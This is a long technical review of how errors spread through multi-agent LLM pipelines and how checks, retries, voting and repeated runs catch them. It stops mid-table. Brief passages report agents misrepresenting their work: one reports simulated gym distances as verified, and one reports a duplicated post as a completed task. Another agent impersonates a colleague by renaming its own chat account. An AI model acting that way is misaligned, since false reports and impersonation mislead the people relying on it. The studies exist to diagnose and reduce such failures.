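In August 2026, Chen and colleagues measured how errors spread by deliberately inserting faults into a chain of arithmetic stages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the chain, using the result of each stage in the next. The prompt for one early stage contained one of five faults: a failing tool, an ambiguous instruction, polluted context, conflicting results from other agents, or an action taken too early. They tested each fault in 30 runs.

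They then repeated the experiment with the same calculations presented as a loan approval, with an intake officer, a risk analyst, a compliance officer and an approval manager.

| Fault | Right final answer: arithmetic | Right final answer: loan approval | Later stages spoiled: arithmetic | Later stages spoiled: loan approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing tool | 100% | 70% | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Ambiguous instruction | 30% | 40% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
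| Polluted context | 0% | 0% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Conflicting results | 0% | 0% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Premature action | 0% | 0% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

When the tool failed, the model did the sum itself. When the instruction was ambiguous, it guessed the intended operation correctly in about a third of runs. It never recovered from the other three faults, which gave no error message. The loan setting lowered recovery from tool failures by nine runs out of 30, which is unlikely to be due to chance. It raised recovery from ambiguous instructions by only three runs, which could easily be due to chance.

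On the arithmetic version, the Claude models Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 behaved similarly, also recovering from every tool failure. When instructions were ambiguous, Sonnet recovered in 33% of a new set of runs, Haiku in 20% and Opus in 10%. Only Opus recovered from any of the three hidden faults, and it did so in three of 30 runs with conflicting results. Stronger models therefore didn't reliably recover from more errors.

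Retrying didn't help with the hidden faults. The faulty material was still in the prompt, so the model reproduced the mistake and the system took longer to detect it. In the margin example, rerunning the calculation step would produce 3.8 points every time. A retry makes sense after a timeout because conditions may be different on the next attempt.

In another 750 runs, Chen and colleagues varied the length of the chain. The number of spoiled later stages, averaged across all faults except tool failures, rose from 0.93 in a three-stage chain to 4.67 in a seven-stage one. Tool failures did not spread at any chain length.

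### How much the arithmetic chain builds in

The growth in spoiled stages with chain length is weak evidence about the model, because when every stage calculates with the previous result, one wrong number makes all the following numbers wrong. The three hidden faults spoiled every later stage at every length, so the number of spoiled stages was always two fewer than the total number of stages. The model's behavior could affect the count only with the ambiguous instructions, which spoiled an average of 3.7 of the five later stages in the longest chain.

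In some real pipelines, an early error can leave the final answer correct. If B's worker misreads a page number, the margin is still right, and even a wrong income figure may not change the winner. A chain of sums scored by exact match has no such harmless errors, so it is close to the worst case.

The zero recovery rates are also partly a result of the design, because the model often lacked the information to repair the fault. In a further test, the researchers told the model to look for faulty inputs and correct them. When the prompt also contained the correct result from the previous stage, the model recovered in 67% of 24 runs with faults other than tool failures. Without that result it recovered in 8%, no better than the ordinary runs in a similar test, so the instruction alone added almost nothing. This is the best evidence in the paper that r depends on the information available to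 a later stage.

The experiment also didn't test messages between separate agents, because a single model played all the stages, with the faults written into its prompt. Zero recoveries in 30 runs is compatible with a true recovery rate of up to about 11%. The difference between a visible tool failure and a hidden wrong value is probably real, but the exact rates apply only to this setup.

### Where errors enter long runs

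*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) examines naturally occurring errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that required web searches, files or code. For each run, a Claude model read the entire log and recorded where the first fatal error entered, how it passed through later steps and when it became visible.

In the 88 runs with numbered steps, the error typically entered 18% of the way through the run and became visible after a further 67%. Across all 95 runs, later steps reused the wrong information a median of five times (range two to eight) before the error became visible. An error can't travel that far in the margin pipeline, where a mistake in the split reaches the final answer in four handoffs. Often one agent reached a false conclusion and sent it to another, which acted on it.

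Wrong decisions made with adequate information started 42% of the failures, invented facts or results started 26%, and observations that an agent misread or dropped started 11%. Misread or dropped observations, the kind of error closest to B's swapped digits, surfaced after a median of 8.5 steps, compared with 6 for wrong decisions and 5 for inventions. This difference is uncertain because there were only ten such observations.

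The study's most useful finding is that agents rarely acted on evidence of an error. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on. For example, one agent noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated but still reported the gyms as verified.

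In one such run, from another collection, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Two observations showed what had gone wrong, but the agent never went back to them.

Some agent, tool or check flagged a problem in 29 of the failed runs, but no response completely removed the wrong information. The typical response was a new plan that changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the same problem returned. This doesn't show that repair is impossible, because a run whose error was removed would probably have succeeded and so been excluded from a study of failures. For the same reason, the 95 runs can't be used to estimate r.

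Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. They judged that it would not have been enough in 56 others, because the fault lay in a plan, a task description or a stopping rule that the restored agent would have followed again. They didn't rerun any agents to test these judgements.

Code outside the agents caused some of the failures. In 26 of 58 runs of one system in the wider collection, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then replaced a clear error message with a normal-looking final answer that no agent had produced.

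The annotations need some caution because no human checked a sample of them. But the source collection included human labels for the decisive mistake in each of the 88 runs with numbered steps. The model's choice was within one step of the human's in 52 of those runs, and it was earlier than the human's more often than it was later.

### Injected and natural errors compared

Injecting errors shows cause and effect because the researcher knows exactly what went wrong and when. But the researcher also decides which errors occur and how much evidence against them remains. In the arithmetic chain, the model usually lacked the correct value, whereas in most of the natural failures, agents ignored available evidence that contradicted the error. A later stage can therefore fail to repair an error because it lacks the source or because it doesn't use the evidence it has. Giving B's report to the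 final-answer stage would remove the first obstacle but perhaps not the second.

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a comparison to study natural errors in *SWE-Milestone*. They divided the histories of seven open-source software projects into 98 development goals. Agents worked on each goal twice, once starting from a correct copy of the code and once from the code they had written for the earlier goals. The scores combine how much of the new functionality works with how much of the existing functionality still works.

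The best models scored over 80% when they started from correct copies, but none scored above 38.03% when they built on their own work. Claude Opus 4.6 had that top score. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The goals were the same in both cases, so difficulty can't explain the gap. Some of it may come from the longer history that the agents had to manage, but the details suggest that inherited errors were a cause. Agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady rate, while the damage to existing features accumulated.

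Deng and colleagues also tracked individual software tests in the runs of Claude Opus 4.6, from a test's first failure until it passed again or the run ended. Failures inherited from earlier goals made up a growing share of failures towards the end. The agent could read all the code and run tests, so it was much better placed to repair errors than a model that receives only a few figures.

### Separating inherited errors from new ones

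A success rate can fall because later steps make more mistakes of their own or because they inherit earlier ones. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two causes by scoring every step. The benchmark contains 68 data-analysis tasks with an average of 33 requests each, and every request has its own reference answer. A later request may reuse a filter or definition from many requests earlier, change it temporarily, or go back to an older version.

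They divided the causes of wrong answers into four groups:

- **Inherited errors:** the agent did the current request correctly but started from a wrong earlier result.
- **State errors:** the agent used, updated or restored the wrong version of a result or definition.
- **Memory errors:** the agent failed to recall relevant information.
- **Ordinary errors:** the agent made a new mistake in coding, planning, reasoning or following instructions.

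The first three groups together caused from 52% of failures (GPT-5.4) to 69% (Kimi K2.6). Inherited errors were the largest group. Improving the step where an inherited error appears won't fix it. For example, if B's margin is wrong because of an extraction error, a better calculator won't correct it.

The coding agent Codex assigned causes to 3,207 wrong answers. People who classified 200 of them without seeing its labels agreed with Codex in 81.5% of cases. That agreement is high enough to support the broad division, though inherited errors may be hard to distinguish from the use of a wrong version.

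The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48.45% of requests correctly. Across the models, accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first tenth of a task and the last. Inherited errors don't account for all of this drop, since some kinds of request are harder than others. Models averaged 44% on requests that set up a new definition or result and 22% on those that returned to an older version. The models also took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a task than early, which gave them fewer chances to notice an old mistake.

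Xu and colleagues then tried clearing the stored variables and intermediate results once during each task, while GPT-5.4 kept the conversation. This slightly improved runs that had been going badly and clearly hurt those that had been going well. The fresh start may have removed bad results from the weak runs and good results from the strong ones. But the researchers grouped the runs by the same scores they used as the baseline, so chance alone would make some weak runs look better and some strong ones look worse the second time.

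## Where to place checks and how to recover

A check sits between stages and can stop, correct or flag an output before a later stage uses it. The faults it catches depend on what it compares the output with.

| Compares the output with | Catches | Misses | Catches B's misread figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A format | Missing fields, text in place of a number | Any wrong value in the right form | No |
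| A rule | Impossible values, years or units that don't match | Wrong values that no rule covers | Only if the rule uses further figures from the report |
| The source document | Misread or invented figures | A wrong or outdated document | Yes |
| A second model | Poor reasoning, unanswered parts of the request | Plausible errors, and errors that both models make | Only if it can open the report |
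| A repeated run | Random slips | Errors that the model makes every time | Probably, if it reads the report again |
| A person | Ambiguous requests, unusual cases | Anything the person doesn't see or have time for | Only if the person opens the report |

A consistency check on B's record does not catch the misread operating income of $86.75 million, because the margin and its change both follow from that figure and the years and units match. A source check looks up operating income for 2025 on the page the worker cited and finds 68.75. Because the two numbers differ, the pipeline does not pass the record on.

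The check needs to include the row and column, because code that only searched the page for the extracted number would reject 86.75 but accept B's pre-tax profit in place of its operating income. No comparison with this report can reveal that B has since published a corrected one.

A rule can also catch the misread figure if it uses new evidence. Suppose the worker also extracts B's operating costs of $481.25 million. Code can subtract them from the revenue of $550 million, get $68.75 million and find the mismatch.

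A second model used as a checker catches fewer errors when it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Anchan and Sen assume, without measuring it, that the share of errors caught is the checker's normal catch rate multiplied by one minus its dependence on the first model. With a normal catch rate of 80% and a dependence of 0.5, the checker would catch 40% of errors.

Wang and colleagues had a Claude model review the 95 failed runs described earlier and judge which controls would have detected the error and been able to act on it. An independent judge reading the evidence that the agents had ignored would have done so in 74% of the runs, and a task description fixed at the start in 67%. The figure was 43% for checking beliefs against the environment before acting, 38% for source labels on stored facts, and 33% for human review. Source labels were most often the most direct remedy, mainly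 because a rule against storing unsourced claims would have kept out invented facts. These figures are informed guesses, because nobody reran the agents with any of the controls.

### One check at the end or one at each handoff

Singh and Pawar tested where to put checks in a pipeline of four agents that run in sequence. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns the results into 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checks the text for internal consistency. Only the researcher sees the filings. On 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about such filings, they altered 346 figures in the researcher's output, changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

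In the first test, all four agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and two checkers examined the output of every stage. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without seeing the filings, and a program compared numbers with reference values.

| Errors detected in the output of | GPT-4o | Matching program | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
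| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Other models, checking only the researcher's output, detected between 51.4% (Llama 3 70B) and 87.0% (Qwen3.5) of the errors. They found altered percentages more easily than altered dollar amounts, which often looked plausible. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for these models, and a model that flagged everything would detect 100% of the errors.

The second test used Gemini 2.5 Flash for the agents and compared three versions of the pipeline. One had no checks, one ran a matching program after the last agent, and one ran the same program at each of the three handoffs and passed corrections on.

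| | No check | Check at the end | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports without any | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The first check caught 75.4% of the altered figures, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. Together they caught 76.9%. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than its method, and that developers should put effort into the first handoff before the others.

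### How far the conclusion holds

The check at the end could detect errors but not correct them or send the report back. That version therefore ran the same agents as the version without checks, and the 2.3-point difference is presumably chance. In the first test, a similar program still detected 67.1% of the errors in the last agent's text. If the end check could have returned those reports for correction, it might have removed many of the errors.

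In the Gemini pipeline with no checks, 39% of the altered figures had also disappeared by the final report, and a checker can't flag a figure that is no longer there. The first test counted all 346 errors at every stage, so the fall from 72.0% to 50.9% probably reflects both errors that became harder to detect and errors that had disappeared.

The matching program was also given reference values that a working pipeline wouldn't have. In the first test, these included the correct answers and the researcher's output from before the alterations. The handoff checks also used reference values, but the paper doesn't specify which. A working pipeline would have to find each value in the filing, and might fail to.

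The falling catch rates understate how well the later checks worked, because fewer errors were left to find. The analyst's text still contained 70.2% of the altered figures, and the writer's contained 24.6%. If each check flagged only altered figures that were still present, the second check caught about 74% of them and the third about 43%.

These figures also weaken the case for giving priority to a check at the first handoff, although nobody tested that check alone. It flagged 75.4% of the errors, yet 70.2% still appeared in the analyst's text, compared with 92.2% in the pipeline without checks. The analyst may have ignored many of the corrections, or repeated the wrong figures next to the right ones. The difference was larger after the second check, with 24.6% of the errors appearing in the writer's text, compared with 65.9% without checks.

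To predict survival, Singh and Pawar multiply the three miss rates:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%.

In the measured results, 16.2% of errors reached the final report. They attribute the gap to reformatted numbers that the program failed to match. But multiplying the checks' miss rates is also wrong in principle, because it assumes the misses are independent. The three checks used the same method and mostly missed the same errors. About 85 errors got past the first check, and the other two caught only about five of them, so 23.1% escaped all three. Fewer reached the final report because some of the escaped errors disappeared on their own. If the escaped errors survived at the same rate as in the unchecked pipeline, 0.231 × 0.607 = 14.0% would reach the report. The remaining 2.2 points would then be errors that a check flagged but no agent corrected.

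The loss in quality is uncertain too. The score fell by 0.51 relative to the version with an end check and by 0.23 relative to the version with no checks, and those two versions differed from each other by 0.28. The scoring model's ratings measured internal consistency and couldn't reflect accuracy. One clear harm was that in 87 of the 266 cases that a check caught, a later agent dropped the wrong figure without inserting the right one, leaving a gap in the report.

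The fall in survival from 60.7% to 16.2% is far too large to be chance. Checks that have the right values and can pass on corrections remove most large errors. But the experiment doesn't show that the same kind of check would fail at the end of the run. The better argument for checking B's figure straight after extraction is that the worker still has the report open, and a failed check means repeating one extraction instead of the whole run. Small errors may still get through, because the program accepts differences of up to 2%. For example, it would accept $68.57 million in place of $68.75 million.

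### What to do when a check fails

A pipeline can respond to a failure in six ways, from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Response | Suits | Makes things worse when |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the same call | Timeouts and other faults that may pass | The service is overloaded, or the first call took effect |
| Retry with the error message | Calls that the model can correct | The model makes up a value that will pass the check |
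| Use another tool or source | A tool that is down or lacks the document | The substitute answers a slightly different question |
| Make a new plan | Steps that can't lead to an answer | The plan keeps the false belief or discards good results |
| Give a partial answer and state the gap | Requests with some parts complete | Another program treats the answer as complete |
| Hand over to a person | Decisions that need authority or outside knowledge | The person gets too many cases or too little evidence |

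The code doesn't have to try all six in turn. For instance, if the system lacks permission to open B's report, only a person can help.

**Retries.** If a search times out 10% of the time and attempts are independent, all three attempts fail in one request out of a thousand. During an outage they all fail together, so the code should wait longer after each failure and eventually stop. Repeating the same call also doesn't fix a hidden fault in the input. An error message can help if it includes the evidence, such as "Page 41 gives 68.75". If the message is only "value out of range", the model may just try another number. When the code already has the right value, it should replace the wrong one itself, because the agents in the handoff experiment often failed to apply corrections.

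In *MASIF* (2026), a study of errors inside multi-agent runs, annotators found that agents corrected their own mistakes in 20.3% of cases and worked around them in 14.3%.

**Alternatives.** *ClimateAgent* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for climate research that writes eight versions of a download script and runs them in turn until one works. The versions can request different regions, averaging periods and variables, so the first one that runs may download the wrong data. The system produced a report for all 85 test tasks, but producing a report doesn't show that it is correct. In the margin pipeline, a news article might replace B's missing report but give an "adjusted" margin that leaves out some costs. The substitute has to pass the same source and unit checks as the original.

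Agents often need prompting to abandon a failing approach. Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, studied agents that operate Android apps. In 20 of a single agent's 105 failed runs, the main fault was repeating the same failing action. Their larger system includes code that detects loops by looking for repeated pairs of screen and action. The first time it finds a loop, it warns the model. If it finds another before the agent reaches a new screen, it marks the current step as failed and forces a new plan. A separate check of the finished task can also force a new plan, but at most twice. Without such a limit, a planner can keep producing new versions of a plan that can't work.

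If B's report stays unavailable, the pipeline can still report A's gain, but it shouldn't name a winner. A person who takes over needs the request, the results so far, the failed check and a link to the source. Someone who sees only "+3.8 points, approve?" is no more likely to catch the misread figure than the final-answer stage was.

### Repeating an action that changes data

Searching for B's report twice does no harm, but sending an email, publishing a post or making a payment twice can do harm. The agent can't tell from a timeout whether the action failed or only the confirmation did.

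Checking whether an action took effect before repeating it reduces the risk of duplicates but doesn't remove it. In a test described in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a LinkedIn announcement and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts and then published again. The first post took effect late, so the announcement appeared twice, and the agent reported the task as completed.

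An idempotency key, an identifier sent with the request, gives better protection because a service that supports such keys carries out at most one request with each key. In another test from the same study, Claude Opus 5.5 attached a key to its first attempt, which made it safe to retry without checking first. If the service doesn't support keys, the agent can only check whether the action has taken effect, and *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) acknowledges that this leaves a short period in which duplicates can occur.

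In that paper, the key is calculated from the agent, the type of action, the content and the approximate time. This can go wrong with a language model because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the model rewrites the request on each attempt. If it changes one word of an email, the key changes. A retry that falls into the next time period also gets a new key. It is safer for code to save the original request and its key and resend both unchanged.

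Restoring an agent to an earlier state has a similar problem. The restore erases the agent's record of any payment it has made since then but doesn't reverse the payment, so the agent may pay again. The pipeline needs a record of completed actions that a restore doesn't erase.

### Voting on repeated steps

A pipeline can also run a step several times and keep the most common result. If B's extraction is right 95% of the time and the attempts fail independently, the chance that at least two of three are right is

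0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 99.3%.

If all six uncertain steps in the margin pipeline improved this much, the chance of getting them all right would rise from 74% to 96%, but this would take three times as many model calls.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that used voting on each move to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. For each move, GPT-4.1 mini received the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned one move and the new position. MAKER kept asking until one reply had three more votes than any other, and it finished the puzzle without an error.

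Let p be the chance that one vote is right and k the required lead. In the worst case, all the wrong votes agree, and the right reply wins with probability

p<sup>k</sup> / (p<sup>k</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>).

For s steps, the chance of no errors at all is (1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>)<sup>−s</sup>. The table applies this to the million-move puzzle.

| Chance that one vote is right | No voting | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
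|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 0% | 34% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 0% | 35% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. When p is close to 1, a lead of three takes little more than three votes per step. But the steps must be small, because two replies count as the same only if they match exactly. If each call produced 1,000 moves and each move was 99% reliable, matching replies would be so rare that the cost would rise about 23,000-fold.

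MAKER also discarded replies that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Replies beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The remaining errors rarely fell on the same move. In two earlier runs on the same 10,000 random moves, no move was wrong in both. One move in the full puzzle still took 18 votes. The paper prints two wrong replies for that move, and in both the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one.

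### When the votes share an error

Voting lowers accuracy if the model is usually wrong on a step. If the model is right 40% of the time and the wrong votes agree, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right result 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of five gives it only 12% of the time.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps where voting fails in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. With 11 pieces on each side, voting raised o4-mini's success rate from 14% to 76%. With 13, it failed every run, with or without voting. GPT-5.2 with voting solved 96% of puzzles with 16 pieces on each side but none with 15, where it was usually wrong on certain moves. Pushkin and Abbé then had the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, so that a bad move might cause a visible contradiction. This raised o4-mini's success rate with 13 pieces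 on each side to 76%. The method can't help when the first votes all agree on the same wrong move.

Shared errors are common outside puzzles. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models approving or rejecting factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions. They estimated the correlation between two voters' underlying tendencies to err. The median correlation was 1.00 for repeated votes by the same model, and taking the majority of three such votes brought almost no benefit. The correlation averaged about 0.6 for open-weight models from different families.

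With a correlation of ρ, even an unlimited number of equally good voters leaves an error rate of

Φ(−Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 95% and ρ = 0.6, this is 1.7%. Three independent voters would reach 0.7%.

MAKER's errors coincided so rarely because its moves were almost equally easy, whereas real questions vary in difficulty. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) derives the limit this variation puts on voting. As one model casts more votes on each question, its accuracy levels off at the share of questions on which its most common answer is right.

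Using several models doesn't guarantee better accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer from 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

If B's report is a blurred scan in which 6 looks like 8, repeated readings may all return the same wrong figure. Reading a different copy once would help more than adding ten more votes from the scan.

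### What checks cost

Checks in ordinary code add little overhead. The three handoff checks in Singh and Pawar's pipeline added about 0.9 seconds in total and made no model calls. Checking with a second model adds at least one call per check, and a vote that requires a lead of three at least triples the calls for that step, although those calls can run at the same time.

False alarms can be a bigger drawback than the extra work of running a check. Suppose 50 of 1,000 records are wrong, and a check catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the correct ones. It raises 40 real alarms and about 48 false ones. The false alarms add little work if an alarm only triggers a second extraction, but if it withholds the answer, users lose about 48 right answers to avoid 40 wrong ones.

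Singh and Pawar report a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, which is the share of alarms that were false (one in 266), not the share of correct figures that a check flagged. They planted two or three errors in every question, so the same checks would produce a larger share of false alarms in a pipeline with fewer errors.

A developer using several checkers can choose how many must approve a result. Requiring all of them lets fewer errors through but rejects more correct results. Li and Hai chose the number according to how harmful each of these two mistakes was relative to the other, which lowered their measure of loss from 60.25 under majority voting to 52.50. Also allowing for correlated errors lowered it only to 50.77. A developer who knows the checkers' error rates and how harmful each mistake is can therefore get most of the benefit without modelling correlations.

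The agent also has to repair the errors that a check finds. Favreau and colleagues' system reads text back after typing it into an app. It found 14 mismatches in 387 of these checks, but the agent then entered the right text in only two cases. Removing this check, the loop detector or the final check of the task made no significant difference to the success rate, though the test could have missed an effect of several percentage points. Turning on a set of mechanisms that included checks, better perception and a memory raised a single agent's success rate from 41.7% to 53.3%, so the gain can't be attributed to the checks alone. The full system, which also divides the work among five agents, took 281 seconds per task, compared with 137 for the single agent.

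## Measuring a pipeline and finding the stage that failed

Favreau and colleagues could estimate what their checks contributed because they ran the system with and without them on the same tasks. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark for such a comparison. A developer who wants one can follow six steps:

1. Define success for each kind of request.
2. Build a test set with single, compound and unanswerable requests.
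3. Run every request several times.
4. Score the final answers and the output of each stage.
5. Compare the pipeline with a single model call and with a single agent at the same cost.
6. Replace one stage's output with a correct one, rerun the later stages, and count how many more answers are right.

### Success and the test set

For the operating-margin request, a grader that checks only the winner is too lenient. A pipeline that guesses would pass half the time, and one that misreads a figure can still correctly name A. A stricter grader also checks that both margin changes are right.

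| Kind of request | Example | Successful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Single | What was A's revenue in 2025? | $220 million |
| Compound | Which company raised its operating margin more from 2024 to 2025, A or B? | A, with changes of 2.0 and 0.5 points |
| Unanswerable | The same question, with B's report removed from the search tool | A's change, a statement that B's report is unavailable, and no winner |
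| Ambiguous | Did the margin improve? | A question about which company and years the user means |

You can easily make a working request unanswerable by removing something it needs. *TRACE* (2026) uses a benchmark, CAR-bench, that removes a required tool, parameter or result, so the agent should admit that it can't do the task. Keeping the original request in the test set too exposes a pipeline that declines everything.

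The developer should report a score for each kind of request, because the overall average depends on how common each kind is. Suppose a pipeline succeeds on 95% of single requests, 80% of compound ones and 40% of unanswerable ones. With equal numbers of each, it averages 72%. If 70% of requests are single, 25% compound and 5% unanswerable, it averages 88.5%.

The grader needs testing too. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of requests to simulated web services. Before any model attempted a task, they ran the task's grader three times. It had to reject a run that did nothing, accept the reference solution, and reject a version in which they had corrupted the evidence for each check. A reviewer still found six ways to make the finished grader accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. For the margin request, a developer could test the grader on an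 empty reply, the correct record, and records that each have one wrong year, unit or value.

### Final states, assertions and model judges

If a pipeline changes data, a program can compare the database after the run with the state the task requires. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) does this for 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order. Each task has several checks, each scored 0 or 1, and the task's score is their product, so one failed check fails the task. The checks also look for unwanted changes, such as a refund on someone else's order. Any sequence of calls that produces the right state passes. Many of the failed runs made valid tool calls and ended normally.

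A final-state check can miss a wrong or incomplete reply to the user. Wan and colleagues required both the right state and the right answer. On long tasks that at least one model had passed, 77% of the failed runs reached the right state and failed only on the answer. Some of these failures may have been minor, because the grader also rejects a correct number given inside a sentence, but a program that accepts only a number would reject it too.

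The margin pipeline changes no data, so its grader has to compare the fields of the answer with reference values. A developer could also use an idea from Wan and colleagues, whose simulated services return a distinctive value that an agent can obtain only by making the right calls. For the margin pipeline, the developer could put a copy of B's report with altered figures in the test collection. A pipeline that answered from the model's memory would give the published figures and fail.

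**Assertions** are statements that must be true of a successful run. Shu and colleagues used them to evaluate the AWS system in December 2024, averaging four to seven per scenario. User-side assertions cover what the user can observe, such as "the reply names company A". System-side assertions cover the rest, such as "B's worker opened the 2025 report". One model played the user, another made up the tools' results, and GPT-4o judged each assertion. A conversation succeeded only if every assertion was true.

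Three people also judged 90 of the conversations without seeing the assertions. Their majority verdict on overall success matched GPT-4o's in 87% to 97% of conversations, depending on the domain. Agreement was lowest, at 77%, on whether the supervisor had done its own job in the software scenarios. The automatic method passed at least 90% of those conversations and the people passed 87%, so they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Assertions also catch only the problems their author thought of, and the tool results in this test were invented, so it could not reveal problems with the real tools.

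**Model judges** can score a free-text answer without a list of assertions, but they may give a high score to a wrong answer that is well written. In the FlowScout study, the judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 on correctness, completeness, relevance and clarity, and Hao and colleagues averaged the four scores. Suppose the margin pipeline misreads B's income and replies, "B, by 3.8 points against 2.0." A judge could give this answer 0 for correctness and 1 for each of the other three, an average of 0.75.

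The study's results suggest that something like this happened. AFlow's generated workflows never called a real tool, yet they averaged 0.62, compared with 0.63 for ReAct with tools. Their answers to weather questions scored 0.57. A developer who uses a model judge should therefore score correctness separately and compare a sample of the judge's scores with human judgements.

### Comparing the tool calls with a reference

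Hao and colleagues also scored the calls themselves. Their measure, tool correctness, is

TC = length of the longest matching subsequence / length of the longer sequence.

The matching subsequence is the longest list of calls that appears in the same order in both the run and a reference log, with other calls allowed in between. Two calls match only if the tool names and arguments are identical. Dividing the length of the matching subsequence by the length of the run or the reference log, whichever is longer, penalises both missing and unnecessary calls.

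In this example, the reference for the margin request has four calls: find A's report, compute A's change, find B's report, and compute B's change. The log identifies the figures in each calculation only by company.

| Run | Matching calls | TC | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference calls | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | Right |
| An unnecessary search first, then the reference calls | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | Right |
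| Both searches, then both calculations | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | Right |
| B's two calls, then A's | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | Right |
| One call to a database that lists both changes | 0 of 4 | 0.00 | Right |
| The reference calls, with B's income misread | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | Wrong |

The database route is valid and probably the best of the six, but it scores zero. Shu and colleagues chose assertions partly to avoid penalising such alternatives, although an assertion about which agent must do a job can also penalise a valid route. Scoring A's and B's calls separately would correct the scores in rows where only the order differs. A developer can also keep several reference logs and score each run against the closest one.

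FlowScout's workflows averaged 0.75 for tool correctness, compared with 0.39 for ReAct. Part of that lead comes from FlowScout's search, which used tool correctness as half of its reward. On weather questions, ReAct scored 0.19 for its tool calls but 0.64 for its answers. ReAct may have found other valid routes, or the judge may have scored its answers too high. Tool correctness is more useful for a fixed workflow. The code allows only one order of calls, so a sudden drop in the score points to wrong arguments or a fault in the code.

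### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated runs separate two abilities that a single run mixes together. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> and pass^k = p<sup>k</sup>.

The three systems below all succeed on 90% of single attempts.

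| Success rate by task | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | Almost 100% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the rest | Almost 100% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

A developer has to calculate pass^8 for each task and then average the results, because the overall average alone isn't enough to calculate it. Pass@k is useful when something, such as a software test, can pick out the successful attempt. A user who asks the margin question gets one answer and has no such test, so pass^k is the better guide.

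To estimate pass^k from n runs of a task with c successes, count the groups of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the matching estimate for pass@k, which is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

These estimates are right on average but can be far off for one task. *AgentWorld* (2026) calculates pass^8 for a task with eight successes in ten runs. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight runs contains no failure, so the estimate is 2.2%, which the paper presents as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the true success rate is 80%, that chance is 17%. With nine successes the estimate would have been 20%, and with ten it would have been 100%. A test set therefore needs many tasks, and k should be well below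 n.

Running each task more times doesn't replace testing more tasks, because five attempts at one task share its difficulty. Wan and colleagues calculated that treating such attempts as independent would have made their margins of error about half as wide as they should have been.

### Repeated runs in 2026

Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 business tasks 20 times with 18 models. Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate on single attempts.

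| Model | One attempt | At least one of 20 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | – | 47.5% |
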